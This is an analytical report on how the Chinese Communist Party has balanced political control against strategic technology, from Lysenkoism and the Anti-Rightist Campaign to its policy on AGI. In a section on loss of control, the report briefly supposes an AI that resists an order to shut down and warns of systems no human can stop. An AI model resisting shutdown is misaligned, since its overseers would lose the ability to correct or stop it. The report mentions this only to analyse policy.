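# How the Chinese Communist Party has weighed political control against strategic technology, and what that implies for AGI

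## The Party, its aims and the kinds of control it exercises

The Chinese Communist Party ("the Party") has governed China since 1949. Its leaders have repeatedly wanted a technology while distrusting the people who made it or the people who would use it. Forecasters now cite how those leaders responded when they debate whether the Party would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Some think the Party is so attached to its own power that it will refuse to build AGI. Others answer that it built the atomic bomb and let in the internet. The two sides often mean different things by "control".

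### How the Party directs the state

A Party hierarchy runs alongside China's cabinet, ministries, courts and legislature, and outranks them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), a province's Party secretary ranks above its governor, a city's Party secretary ranks above its mayor, and so on down to small towns. The armed forces formally serve the Party rather than the country.

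At the end of 2025 the Party had 101.3 million members, according to its annual statistics in Xinhua's *中国共产党党内统计公报* (2026). About 205 of them sit on the Central Committee, which meets at least once a year. The Politburo, a smaller body drawn from the Central Committee, had 23 members in March 2026, and the Central Committee added a general to it in October, as ABC News reported in *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). Seven Politburo members form its Standing Committee, the top decision-making body. Each runs a part of the political system. The second-ranked man is premier, and the third heads the legislature.

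Central commissions, which bring together the senior officials concerned with one subject, now make many of the real decisions. Xi Jinping, the Party's leader since 2012, upgraded some of them from earlier "leading small groups", as Lawrence (2024) notes in *China Primer*. Victor Shih, a political scientist at UC San Diego, told Patel in the interview *Xi Jinping's paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics* that members of the Standing Committee used to hold notionally equal rank and sometimes overruled the general secretary. In a leading group, he said, almost everyone ranks below Xi, so nobody argues with him. Vice premier Ding Xuexiang heads the commission for science.

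The Party's strongest means of control is probably its power over appointments. Its Organization Department chooses people for posts across the Party and the government, and for every position of influence in the country, according to Oxford Analytica's *Party will reassert control over business in China*. In early 2025 only one minister was not a Party member, according to Carbon Brief's *China's political hierarchy*. A separate commission investigates members, including senior ones, for corruption and disloyalty. Between 2022 and March 2026 the Party expelled twelve members of its Central Committee.

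The Party also has organisations inside workplaces. Xinhua counts 1.69 million in enterprises and 1.02 million in public institutions, which include universities, hospitals and research institutes. A 1993 law requires any firm with three or more Party members to have a Party organisation. According to CSIS's *The New Challenge of Communist Corporate Governance*, officials enforced this lightly for almost twenty years, then pushed hard from 2012, and by 2018 the Organization Department reported that 73.1 per cent of private companies had one.

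The number of these cells is clearer than their influence. Almén and Carlsson (2025), in *The Chinese Communist Party's influence over businesses*, report that many observers think the cells in private firms mostly run social activities, but a good deal of research finds that, across many firms, they affect how companies are run. The Party organisation has seats on the board in state-owned firms, but no rule gives it seats in private ones. The state has other means of influencing private firms, such as "golden shares", small stakes with special rights, which it holds in ByteDance, Weibo and Tencent.

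### What the Party wants, and a short history

In its constitution (the English text is Qiushi's *Constitution of the Communist Party of China* (2023)) the Party makes economic development its "central task" and sets out to turn China into "a global leader in science and technology". It also binds itself to the Four Cardinal Principles, one of which is its own leadership, and undertakes to "hold firmly the leading position in ideological work". The drafters did not spell out what should happen when a technology serves one of these aims and endangers another. Leaders have settled that case by case, under very different conditions:

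- 1949: after winning a civil war, the Party proclaims the People's Republic on 1 October, with Mao Zedong as leader.
- 1957: in the Anti-Rightist Campaign the Party punishes its critics, many of them intellectuals.
- 1958–1962: the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise within a few years by moving farmers into communes and setting them to make steel. Tens of millions die in the famine that follows.
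- 1966–1976: the Cultural Revolution. Mao turns students and workers against officials, teachers and experts. Schools and universities close, many of them for years.
- 1978: Deng Xiaoping, now the dominant leader, begins "reform and opening up", which brings in private business and foreign investment and puts science and technology at the centre of development.
- 1989: protesters fill Tiananmen Square in Beijing, asking for political reform and an end to corruption. In June the leadership sends in the army, which kills hundreds of people at the least.
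- 2012: Xi becomes general secretary. He tightens the Party's hold on companies, on ideas and on its own members, and in 2022 breaks with custom by taking a third term.
- 2026: a new Five-Year Plan mentions AGI in March. In October the Central Committee adopts a resolution on discipline inside the Party, a year before Xi's expected fourth term.

Deng's reforms were in large part a reaction to the damage Mao's campaigns had done to the economy and to science. According to The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*, the 1989 protests and the Soviet collapse later taught Chinese leaders to find grievances early, before anyone could build a political challenge on them. The two lessons conflict whenever a technology both makes the country richer and makes it easier for people to organise.

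The Party's leaders are openly preoccupied with its survival. In People's Daily's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), the leadership credits the Party with finding two ways to escape "the historical cycle of rise and fall": oversight by the people, and the Party's reform of itself. Shih told Patel that bad policy in China comes "time and again" from an instinct to preserve power, and that leaders will accept slower growth for a couple of years, or even deaths, rather than let scientists become more independent or loosen their grip on the banks. His account fits Xi's time better than the whole period, because taken literally it doesn't allow for the years after 1978, when the Party gave up much of its power over the economy but kept its monopoly on politics.

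### Five things called control

Control of people is power over who gets a post, who may travel and who goes to prison. Control of ideas is power over what people may teach and argue for, whether in a seminar room, in a laboratory or in print. It differs from control of public information, which is power over what can circulate in the press and online. For example, a government can force a biologist to teach a false theory without censoring any newspapers.

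The Party also controls organisations and money by deciding which groups may exist, who leads them and who gets loans. Shih, for example, describes state banks sending loan applications from robotics or semiconductor firms to an expert group at the industry ministry, which judges whether the technology is real. If the government has declared the sector strategic, the bank gives little weight to whether the firm will make a profit.

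Those four kinds of control are political, whereas control of the technology is the ability of the people who make or own a machine to direct it and stop it. Engineers at a power station usually have this ability, whatever their politics. An AI company that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, gives up much of this control, however loyal its managers are, because anyone can then alter and run a copy.

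A government can lose one of these kinds of control and keep the rest. Chinese censors regularly fail to contain national outrage over a food-safety scandal or a miscarriage of justice, and for some days the Party does not control public information about it. The Party still blocks independent organising, so the anger rarely turns into a movement. *Shooting the Suns* adds that total censorship was never the goal, partly because it would have stifled the openness Chinese science needed to catch up. If that is right, the Party has knowingly accepted imperfect control of information for decades while keeping firm control of organisations.

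### Losing power through AI, and losing control of AI

At the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi (2026) called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). The danger in that case is an AI system that nobody can correct or stop. Shih describes a different fear, that someone abroad, in China or even inside the Party will use AI "as a tool to usurp the Party's power".

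Keeping AI under human control and keeping it under the Party's political control are different problems. An AI that obeys its owner perfectly is a threat to the Party if the owner is a rival, and one that never produces a forbidden sentence might still resist an order to shut down. The problems overlap when no human can stop a system, because the Party cannot stop it either. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) lists AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control" among the Party's worries.

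The remedies differ too. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Chinese "AI safety" standards put the regime's political security first and have developers filter training data and test their models for unacceptable answers. These measures don't help anyone stop a runaway system. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released in September 2025 by two bodies under China's internet regulator, includes "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" that would help with either danger, but it is not binding. A month later, Sheehan and Singer wrote that politically sensitive content was still the main force behind the binding rules.

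Official language often blurs these distinctions. One commentary on the framework, which China Daily reported, lists national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity together as things to protect. Xi's July speech also included a call to "forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that works on the risk of AI escaping human control, presents the line as a warning about that risk. The phrase doesn't specify who would lose control of what. MIRI's reading is the natural one here because Xi had spoken of human control earlier in the speech, but it would be a mistake to apply it to every official who promises "controllable" AI.

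### Six ways of handling the conflict

When leaders have wanted a technology and distrusted the people around it, they have mostly done one or more of the following.

| Way | What the Party does | What happens to its control |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Spares one programme or group from political demands that still bind everyone else | Gives up some control of people and ideas inside that group |
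| Vetting | Decides by background and loyalty who may do sensitive work, and on what conditions | Keeps control of people, and applies it at the door |
| Delegation | Lets experts make decisions that officials made before, within limits the Party sets | Gives up some control of organisations and money |
| Filtering | Admits a technology while blocking selected content, services or connections | Keeps control of public information in a selective form |
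| Delayed restraint | Lets a technology spread, then restricts it once leaders see a political threat | Gives up control of public information or organisations for a time, then takes it back |
| Substitution | Bans a version the state cannot direct and builds one that it can | Keeps control of organisations and money, and may add to it |

The Party really gives up control only through exemption and delegation, and even then it can take back what it granted. Delayed restraint gives up control temporarily, although nobody may know in advance for how long. Vetting, filtering and substitution change how the Party exercises control without reducing it. Leaders can also combine these methods, for instance by sparing a laboratory from political campaigns while vetting everyone who works in it.

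Only cases of exemption or delegation can support the claim that the Party will loosen its control to get AGI, because a successful case of filtering shows that the Party found a way to have the technology without loosening its control much.

### What "AGI" means in Chinese documents

The usual Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), literally "general artificial intelligence". *Tongyong* is the everyday word for "general-purpose", so an official who uses the term may mean a machine that matches people at nearly everything, or only one that handles many tasks, as today's chatbots already do.

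The Chinese term for "artificial general intelligence" can also be translated as "general-purpose AI". The Politburo used it in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. According to ChinaTalk, an article in People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, then explained the term by contrasting it with specialised AI, which points to the second, more modest meaning. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls for "exploring pathways" to its development, in less than half a sentence of a document of about 140 pages. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) accepts either translation and describes the wording as deliberately cautious. On the forum LessWrong, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* took the phrase as a commitment to AGI, but commenters objected that "general-purpose" was the better translation.

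William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese technology at Georgetown University, think the concern about translation is misplaced. They told Kuo, in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, that writers in thousands of Chinese documents use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They add that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising in English as AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* goes further and traces the aim of developing AGI through Party documents back to 2017.

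Hannas and Chang are convincing about scientists and companies, since an author who prints "AGI" beside the Chinese term presumably means AGI. Their finding applies less to the Politburo, because the Party's own newspaper explained the Politburo's wording in the weaker sense. The term alone is weak evidence of the state's aims when it appears in a leadership document, and what the state funds and permits is better evidence.

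This report examines the historical cases to see whether they show that fear of losing control will limit what China builds. A useful answer has to specify what kind of control is meant. Leaders who would never tolerate an independent organisation have sometimes cared little about what a physicist believed. With AGI, they would also have to worry about controlling the machine.

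## Why rulers who fear losing power block some technologies and adopt others

Rulers have often kept out new technology, even though it tends to make a country richer and gives them more to tax. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) attribute this to the "political replacement effect", in which a ruler blocks a change that would benefit the whole country if it makes him more likely to lose power. Those who gain from the change could promise to compensate him, but he can't rely on that promise because he couldn't enforce it once out of power.

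Acemoglu and Robinson argue that groups block technologies to protect their political power, whereas economists had more often blamed groups protecting their incomes, such as monopolists. They reason that a group strong enough to block a technology could instead allow it and use its power to take a share of the gains, so it has a reason to refuse only if the technology would weaken it politically. British landowners kept their political power for most of the nineteenth century, and they tolerated industrialisation even though it lowered the value of their land.

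### How the model works

The model has a ruler, a body of citizens and an endless supply of possible successors. Each period runs as follows:

1. The ruler decides whether to adopt a new technology. Adoption costs nothing and raises output.
2. Chance determines how costly it would be for the citizens to replace him. On average the cost is lower if he has adopted.
3. The citizens keep him or replace him, whichever leaves them better off.
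4. If they replace him, his successor decides whether to adopt, and always does.
5. Whoever is now in power collects taxes.

The argument depends on the assumption in step 2. Without it, the ruler would always adopt the technology, since citizens prefer a ruler who makes them richer. Acemoglu and Robinson give several reasons for believing it. A new technology may enrich the ruler's rivals, who can spend the money on contesting power. It may also make unrest harder to locate. A ruler who knows which regions are restless can station his troops there, but after an economic upheaval he no longer knows and has to spread them thinly. And a ruler who has lasted this long probably suits existing conditions but may not suit new ones.

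Three numbers settle his choice. Adoption multiplies output by α. The ruler's advantage over any challenger is μ if he adopts and γμ if he doesn't, where γ is at least 1. His chance of staying in power is then ½ + μ if he adopts and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) if he blocks. The last term is the support he loses by denying citizens the gain. (Neither chance can go below 0 or above 1.) He adopts when

α × (½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1).

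Suppose the technology raises output by a tenth (α = 1.1) and blocking it doubles the ruler's advantage (γ = 2).

| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Chance of survival if he adopts | Chance of survival if he blocks | Value of adopting against blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 50% | 40% | 0.55 against 0.40 | Adopts |
| 0.3 (moderate) | 80% | 100% | 0.88 against 1.00 | Blocks |
| 0.5 (unassailable) | 100% | 100% | 1.10 against 1.00 | Adopts |

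The effect of political competition is therefore "non-monotonic", meaning that it changes direction as competition increases. A ruler with no advantage over his rivals adopts new technology because the citizens would probably throw him out for holding them back, and a ruler whom nobody can remove adopts it because he has nothing to fear. A ruler in between blocks it because he is fairly safe, but only as long as nothing changes.

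The Chinese Communist Party is hard to place in this table. It has no organised rival, which suggests the bottom row, but its leaders are preoccupied with survival, which suggests the middle one. Their sense of security probably predicts their actions better than their actual security does.

Acemoglu and Robinson also consider the income a ruler draws from the existing order, such as the rents of a landed aristocracy that relies on serfs. The more of this income he would lose along with his office, the more likely he is to block a new technology. An educated workforce makes him less likely to block it, because it makes the technology more profitable.

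### Threats from abroad

An extended version of the model adds a foreign power that may invade and is more likely to succeed against a backward country. Blocking a technology then makes the ruler safer at home but more vulnerable to invasion, so he is less likely to block it when the foreign power is stronger and more advanced.

Russia is the paper's clearest historical case. The country built only one railway line during the thirty-year reign of Nicholas I. Officials feared that factories would gather rebellious workers in the cities and that railways would let them move around. After Russia lost the Crimean War, the next tsar, Alexander II, built railways on a large scale and freed the serfs. Nicholas had reason to fear industrialisation, which brought unrest to the cities and, eventually, the revolution of 1905.

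Japan's rulers had almost prohibited foreign trade before an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853. The country then industrialised quickly while its leaders tightened central control. They took power away from the great lords, their main rivals, and left much of industry to a few wealthy families with close ties to the government. They also chose a constitution that looked representative but kept the ruling group in charge. Japan's leaders adopted industrial technology to hold off foreigners and, at the same time, rearranged domestic politics so that the technology would not remove them from power.

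Mark Zachary Taylor, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, applies a similar idea to whole countries. In *The Politics of Innovation* (2016), he argues that countries innovate most under "creative insecurity", when leaders see more danger from abroad than from rivals at home. Scientific progress creates losers as well as winners, and Georgia Tech quotes him as writing that "the losers resort to politics to slow innovation". A foreign threat counters their resistance because innovation supplies weapons and earns foreign currency for strategic imports.

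To test whether the balance of domestic and external threats affects innovation, Taylor (2018), in *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?*, scored countries from 1, where domestic tensions dominate, to 5, where external threats do. Strikes, inequality and a recent civil war lower a country's score, while dependence on imported food and energy or a long recent history of foreign conflict raises it. He reports that countries under greater external threat tend to innovate more, measured mainly by patents. He classes Taiwan, Israel and South Korea, which have all lived with the prospect of war, as rapid innovators. He doesn't think democracy explains the pattern, because twenty long-standing democracies, from Botswana to Norway, never became leaders in technology.

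Taylor's chart covers 34 countries, but mainland China is not among them. His theory also concerns a country's overall rate of innovation over decades, whereas Acemoglu and Robinson model a ruler's decision about a particular change. A country can file many patents and still ban one communications network. Taylor's work therefore offers little more than a general expectation about any single Chinese decision.

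*Technological Change and the International System* tracks the spread of twenty technologies since 1820. Countries have adopted them in waves that fixed differences between countries do not explain. This suggests an international cause, but that cause could be cheaper machines or freer trade just as well as fear of rivals.

### A worked example

Consider a simplified example with invented numbers. A ruler has a 10 per cent risk of falling to outside pressure, such as a lost war. A new technology would cut that risk to 4 per cent, but it would also help his opponents at home and so add 8 percentage points to his risk of losing power to them.

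| Situation | Outside risk | Added domestic risk | Total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No technology | 10% | 0 | 10% | |
| Technology, no protection | 4% | 8 points | 12% | Refuses |
| Technology, with exemption or filtering | 4% | 3 points | 7% | Adopts |
| Greater outside threat, no technology | 20% | 0 | 20% | |
| Greater outside threat, technology, no protection | 8% | 8 points | 16% | Adopts |

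The ruler refuses at first because the technology adds 8 points of risk and removes only 6. Exemption can change his mind because it lets him loosen control over one laboratory rather than every university, and filtering can because it lets him admit a network while blocking some of what is on it. In the last two rows, the outside threat is so great that he adopts the technology without any such protection.

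The example adds the risks together for simplicity. Acemoglu and Robinson instead multiply the chances of surviving each danger, which would give 11.7 per cent in the second row rather than 12. The example also leaves out the wealth that a technology brings and any domestic risk the ruler would face with or without it.

Even under the greater outside threat, the ruler would prefer to have protection, because it would lower his total risk from 16 to 11 per cent. So a government that filters or vets a technology might have adopted it without those controls and added them only to be safer. Anyone who argues from such precedents to AGI has to find out whether the government would have refused the technology without the controls.

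### Loyalty against competence

Safeguards usually make a technology less useful. If those in the third row weakened the technology so that it cut the outside risk only to 8 per cent, the total risk would be 11 per cent, and the ruler would again do better to refuse it.

Choosing subordinates for their loyalty protects a ruler but often leaves him with less competent ones. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin examined this tradeoff in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), where a vizier is a ruler's close subordinate. A competent vizier is useful because he can tell which plots against the ruler are likely to succeed, but he can also tell when he would gain by joining one. A less able man can't judge the odds as well, so he is a safer choice. Rulers who are weak and vulnerable therefore tend to pick loyal mediocrities. *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), an article by one of the two researchers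 in The Moscow Times, described the model as a "toy" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often no use for precise forecasts.

Appointments in the Chinese army offer some evidence for the trade-off. Mattingly (2022), in *How the Party Commands the Gun*, collected data on more than 10,000 of them, treating a past career tie to a top leader as a sign of loyalty and combat experience as a sign of professional skill. Around the protests and leadership splits of the late 1980s, and again around the fall of the politician Bo Xilai in 2012, the share of generals on the Central Committee with such ties rose from 21 to 39 per cent. When tension with the United States over Taiwan grew from the late 1990s, the share with combat experience rose from 6 to 23 per cent. Jetter and Swasito (2024), in *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*, reproduced the main results from his data.

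Mattingly found that leaders usually looked for both qualities and favored one over the other mainly in a crisis. His theory makes no prediction for periods when foreign and domestic threats are both high, which is when a strategic technology poses the hardest choice. His findings about generals also may not fully apply to scientists, because he measured ties to individual leaders, and a physicist may be loyal to the Party without having a patron in it.

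Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, doubts that danger pushes dictators to choose competent armies as reliably as earlier theories held. He considers threats from popular uprisings and rebellions, not foreign armies. He argues that a competent army has less reason to fight for the current ruler because it often survives a change of regime intact. Good rocket engineers may also have less reason to support the ruler, since any later government would want to employ them.

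### What the theory predicts, and what would count against it

The theory predicts that rulers will adopt a technology if it reduces the danger from abroad by more than it adds to the danger at home, and that they will limit the domestic danger where they can do so easily. It also predicts that they will tighten controls on a technology after a scare at home, and accept risks they previously refused when a new danger appears abroad. The same government may treat missiles and messaging services quite differently in the same year, because only messaging services give ordinary people a new way to organise.

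A ban on something that posed no plausible political danger would count against the theory that rulers block technologies because they fear losing power. So would a government that relaxed its controls while unrest was growing and nothing had changed abroad. If leaders argued among themselves mainly about money, the theory has not explained their decision, even if it predicted the outcome. Acemoglu and Robinson set the cost of adoption at zero, so their model cannot distinguish a ruler who fears a technology from one who cannot afford it. It also leaves out leaders who suppress a scientific theory because they sincerely believe it is false or because it contradicts their doctrine, rather than to stay in power.

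### Misjudged risks, divided rulers and hindsight

Rulers act on the risks they perceive, and they can misjudge those risks badly. In the nineteenth century, Western powers put pressure on both the Qing dynasty in China and the government of Japan. Japan reformed and joined the great powers, while China declined. *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, which compares the two, calls this a puzzle because China began with wealth and a long-established bureaucracy, while Japan's central authorities had little control over their own territory. On an index that Acemoglu and Robinson reproduce, with Britain in 1900 at 100, industrialisation per person between 1750 and 1913 rose from 7 to 20 in Japan and fell from 8 to 3 in China. The Qing rulers may have underestimated the foreign danger, feared reform more, or tried to reform and failed. A theory based only on the size of the threat cannot distinguish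 between these explanations.

A review of Taylor's book, *The Politics of Innovation* (2017), points out that a country facing imminent attack will put all its resources into defence, leaving little for research that takes ten years to produce results. On that view, only a serious and lasting threat helps innovation, and the outside threats behind China's nuclear programme lasted long enough to qualify.

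The worked example has a single ruler, but a ruling party contains many people who face different risks. A propaganda official may lose his job over a rumour that does the army no harm, and a new weapon might strengthen both the Party and one leader's rivals within it. Acemoglu and Robinson concede that German landowners, and to some extent British ones, owed their security to alliances with other groups, which their model does not explain. The assumption of a single ruler probably fits China under Xi better than China in the 1980s. According to Victor Shih, almost nobody in the leading groups argues with Xi.

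The most serious difficulty is that threats are easy to find in hindsight. A historian can usually find a foreign danger to explain why a government adopted a technology, and there was always some discontent at home to explain why it refused one. Acemoglu and Robinson call their own readings of history "necessarily speculative", and their cases allow more than one interpretation. They suggest that the Crimean defeat both exposed Russia to foreigners and weakened the tsar at home, and in their model a weaker ruler may become either more or less inclined to block technology. They introduce their discussion of external threats partly with Austria-Hungary, whose rulers turned to industry after a domestic uprising, the revolution of 1848.

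A fair test would use speeches, budgets and troop movements from before the decision to establish how leaders saw each danger. This test is hard to apply to the Party because it keeps most records of its top-level discussions secret, and the participants who later wrote memoirs already knew how things had turned out.

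## Ideology placed above science: from the Hundred Flowers to the Anti-Rightist Campaign

In its first decade in power, the Party needed scientists but did not trust them. Most senior scientists had trained in the West, many in the United States, which China was fighting in Korea. The Party made them confess political errors, banned genetics for four years, invited criticism, and then punished many of the people who had offered it. Leaders in these years put control of people and ideas ahead of scientific progress, though it is less clear that they understood how much this would hold science back. Some evidence of their thinking comes from articles that Mao circulated privately to officials in 1957, which the Party later published, perhaps with some editing.

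### Thought remoulding

In the autumn of 1951 the Party launched the Thought Remoulding campaign to turn Western-trained scholars into loyal supporters. *Theory Attached to Practice* (Wang, 2018) follows the campaign through the diary of Zhu Kezhen, a meteorologist with a Harvard doctorate and a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research body. Senior scientists had to criticise themselves in front of their colleagues. Colleagues and former students then denounced them and brought up damaging facts, which pushed everyone to confess more.

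The charges concerned scientists' research as well as their politics. In January 1952 critics at the Academy's botany institute complained that a catalogue of the plants of Hebei province was useless and that the botanists had neglected windbreak forests in the north-east. Zhu had to confess to being influenced by a former president of Harvard and by the ideal of "science for science's sake". He and several others admitted to "worshipping America". Early that year Liu Dawei, an Academy scientist in Shanghai, and his wife killed themselves, and the physicist Wu Youxun, another of the Academy's vice presidents, attempted suicide. The Party then eased the campaign inside the Academy, but not in the universities.

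The stated aim was to make science useful, but Wang thinks that loyalty often mattered more, and that officials demanded practical work partly to secure it. They thought this was safe because they expected technology to come from the Soviet Union. After returning from a Soviet visit in 1953, the physicist Qian Sanqiang urged a deputy minister to start work on semiconductors. The deputy minister told him there was no rush, because China had not yet mastered vacuum tubes and could ask the Soviets for the next technology once it had.

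### Lysenkoism

China received Soviet biology along with Soviet help. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whom Stalin favoured, rejected genetics. He taught that plants pass on characteristics they acquire from their surroundings, and that farmers could therefore quickly adapt crops to new conditions. His followers called the doctrine Michurinism, after a Russian plant breeder. Lysenko won official backing in Moscow in August 1948, and according to *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*, almost all socialist countries then made teaching Michurinism compulsory.

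Le Tianyu, a veteran Party member, led the campaign for Lysenkoism in China. As a dean at Beijing Agricultural University, he drove out C. C. Li, an American-trained geneticist who had translated Lysenko's main book. Li left Beijing in March 1950. *In memory of Prof. C. C. Li* records Li's anger that anyone would use "a purely academic issue" to label someone an enemy, and his view that a geneticist could only declare loyalty to Lysenkoism or escape.

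In 1952 the Party removed Le from his post at the Academy, partly because he treated Western-trained scientists too harshly. But that same year it made his doctrine, Michurinism, the only one allowed and barred biologists from teaching, studying or publishing classical genetics. The leadership believed that Michurinism would raise harvests in time for the first Five-Year Plan and that Western genetics had no practical value.

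Leaders seem to have thought they were picking the better technology, on the word of an ally, and they had silenced the people who could have told them otherwise. The theory that rulers block whatever might weaken them does not explain this choice well, because breeding fruit flies did not threaten anyone's hold on power.

### The reversal of 1956

In 1955 the leadership secretly decided to build an atomic bomb, and by 1956 it wanted more from Chinese scientists. That January the premier, Zhou Enlai, told a conference on intellectuals that the country's science and technology were "still quite backward", and that the state had invested least in research. He blamed officials who gave scientists only simple practical problems, and called for a twelve-year plan to bring the weakest and most urgently needed fields close to the Soviet level. The planners drew up 55 practical tasks. Zhou asked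 what would happen to the disciplines that none of the tasks covered, and the final plan included a 56th task, for basic theory in the natural sciences.

In May the Party's propaganda chief, Lu Dingyi, explained the policy now called the Hundred Flowers. Lu (1957) said that artists and writers should "let a hundred flowers blossom" and that scientists should let a hundred schools of thought contend.

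Genetics was the first real test of the policy. In August 1956 geneticists and Michurinists met in Qingdao at a symposium that Mao had prompted, according to *The influence of Lysenkoism on China's genetics* (Long, 1993). The speakers who defended genetics included Li Ruqi, who had earned his doctorate in the American laboratory of Thomas Hunt Morgan, a founder of the field. The Party lifted the ban on genetics, ended the Michurinist monopoly and resolved to leave scientific disputes to scientists. It had grown wary of depending on Soviet experts, and Soviet and East German biologists had begun to attack Lysenko's doctrine.

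This was delegation, and Mao was still promoting it the following spring. In April 1957, Li published an article on what genetics showed about open debate. Mao retitled it "The Only Correct Way for the Development of Science", wrote an editor's note and had it published in People's Daily on 1 May, as Zhang (2017) recounts in *Professor Ju-Chi Li, one of the pioneers and founders of modern genetics*.

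### How criticism became an offence

In February 1957 Mao gave a speech arguing that people could be in conflict with the government without being its enemies. That spring the Party began a "rectification" of its working methods and asked outsiders to point out its faults. These outsiders included the small "democratic parties" allied with it, whose members included many professors. *Let a Hundred Flowers Bloom* (2024), an edition of the speech with notes by a contemporary, describes a flood of criticism that went well beyond details, with some critics questioning the Party's supremacy.

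From 8 May the Party's newspapers printed the attacks and hardly any replies, which must have looked like tolerance. On 15 May Mao sent officials a private article, now in the *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung* (Mao, 1957). He guessed that among intellectuals outside the Party about 20 per cent were on the Left, 70 per cent in the middle and between 1 and 10 per cent on the Right. "We shall let the Rightists run amuck for a time," he wrote, so that they would discredit themselves and the middle would come over to the Party. He listed science and technology among the fields the Rightists wanted to take over, and admitted that the Communists were weak there.

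Mao also offered reassurances in the same article. He wrote that most of the criticism was valid, including the sharp remarks of Fu Ying, a chemist at Peking University, and that officials would punish people only if they had grossly violated the law. The critics saw neither the threat nor the reassurances, and kept talking for three more weeks.

The counter-attack began with an editorial in People's Daily on 8 June. Later that month, newspapers printed Mao's February speech with six criteria for telling good criticism from bad, which his listeners had not heard. The most important were support for socialism and for the Party's leadership. People who had spoken out in May now faced judgement by criteria published afterwards. In *The Situation in the Summer of 1957*, Mao told provincial leaders in July that the conflict with the Rightists was a "life-and-death contradiction" (Mao, 1957). He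 still said that the Rightists would keep their civil rights and have work, unless they turned to sabotage.

Scientists got their own warning on 5 July, when the Academy's president, Guo Moruo, gave a speech that the Propaganda Department had written. He denounced "some scientists" for thinking that research needed neither planning nor leadership and for wanting "absolute personal freedom". By Guo's standard, it was risky to argue for exploratory research with no obvious use, as Qian Sanqiang had done at a Party congress ten months earlier.

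The Party treated most of those labelled rightists more harshly than Mao had described. It cut their rank and pay and sent the majority to the countryside or the borderlands for "re-education through labour", according to China Rights Forum (2007).

### A trap, or a policy that went wrong?

Many victims concluded that Mao had meant to catch them from the start. Zhu Zheng, an editor who was labelled a rightist in 1957 and later wrote a history of the campaign, argues that Mao called for a hundred schools of thought but intended only two to compete, the bourgeoisie and the proletariat, according to China Unofficial Archives' *New Biographies of the 1957 Rightists*. Mao encouraged this reading. In an editorial of 1 July, *Wen Hui Pao's Bourgeois Orientation Should Be Criticized* (Mao, 1957), he revealed that the Central Committee had ordered newspapers to hold back their replies so that the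 "poisonous weeds" would grow where everyone could see them. He wrote that this was not a covert scheme but an "overt one", because the Party had said in advance that it would pull up weeds. A week later he assured officials in Shanghai, in *Beat Back the Attacks of the Bourgeois Rightists* (Mao, 1957), that "we expected this at the time".

The other reading is that the outburst took Mao by surprise and he turned on the critics. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) tells the story this way. A leader whose policy has just backfired has good reason to say he planned it, so the July texts are poor evidence of what Mao intended in 1956. The May article is much better evidence because he wrote it for his own officials while the criticism was still coming in. It shows that by mid-May he was deliberately letting people incriminate themselves, but not that he had been doing so for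 a year. A trap also didn't require him to rescue genetics, or to promote Li's article two weeks before the May article.

The most plausible account is that the policy was genuine at first, but never extended to questioning the Party's leadership, and became a trap some time in the first half of May. If that is right, the Party loosened its control of ideas, then became alarmed when critics used the opening to challenge its control of organisations. Mao's July article cites Hungary, where an uprising had nearly brought down a communist government the previous autumn, as proof that the Party could not rely on economic change alone. This fits the theory, which predicts that rulers tighten control after a scare.

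The Party didn't bring back the ban on genetics, and by the mid-1960s the field had largely recovered. But geneticists suffered along with other scientists in the new persecution, which punished people for their opinions of the Party. At least in this field, the Party had loosened its control of scientific ideas, such as what could be taught about chromosomes, while tightening its control of people.

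### Who was labelled, and whom the Academy protected

The usual figure for people labelled rightists is about 550,000. It comes from the Party's review of the cases after Mao's death, which, according to China Rights Forum, found that 99.9 per cent of the labels were wrong. He and Wu put the total at nearly half a million, while *The Long-Run Impact of China's Anti-Rightist Campaign on Human Capital*, a thesis from Hong Kong, counts more than a million people who were demoted, dismissed or driven out.

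Bao Tong, a former senior official, compared the 550,000 with a total of five million intellectuals nationwide, in an essay excerpted in China Digital Times' *Anti-Rightist Campaign*. That would be 11 per cent, just above the top of Mao's range. The comparison is rough, because many rightists were not intellectuals in the usual sense. In the 83 county histories that give a breakdown, government officials made up an average of 60 per cent of rightists. Some rightists had done nothing Mao would have recognised as an attack. *Right but not Rightists*, a study of Bo County in Anhui province, found that local leaders applied arbitrary and inconsistent standards and sometimes used the label to settle factional quarrels.

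Nobody seems to have a good national count of the scientists. The firmest number comes from the Academy, whose institutions in Beijing lost 167 people to the campaign, Wang reports, 11 of them professors or associate professors. These losses came even though the Academy's Party secretary, Zhang Jinfu, had persuaded Mao to spare some senior scientists by arguing that China had too few trained scientists to waste them. Scientists in the universities had less protection and fared worse.

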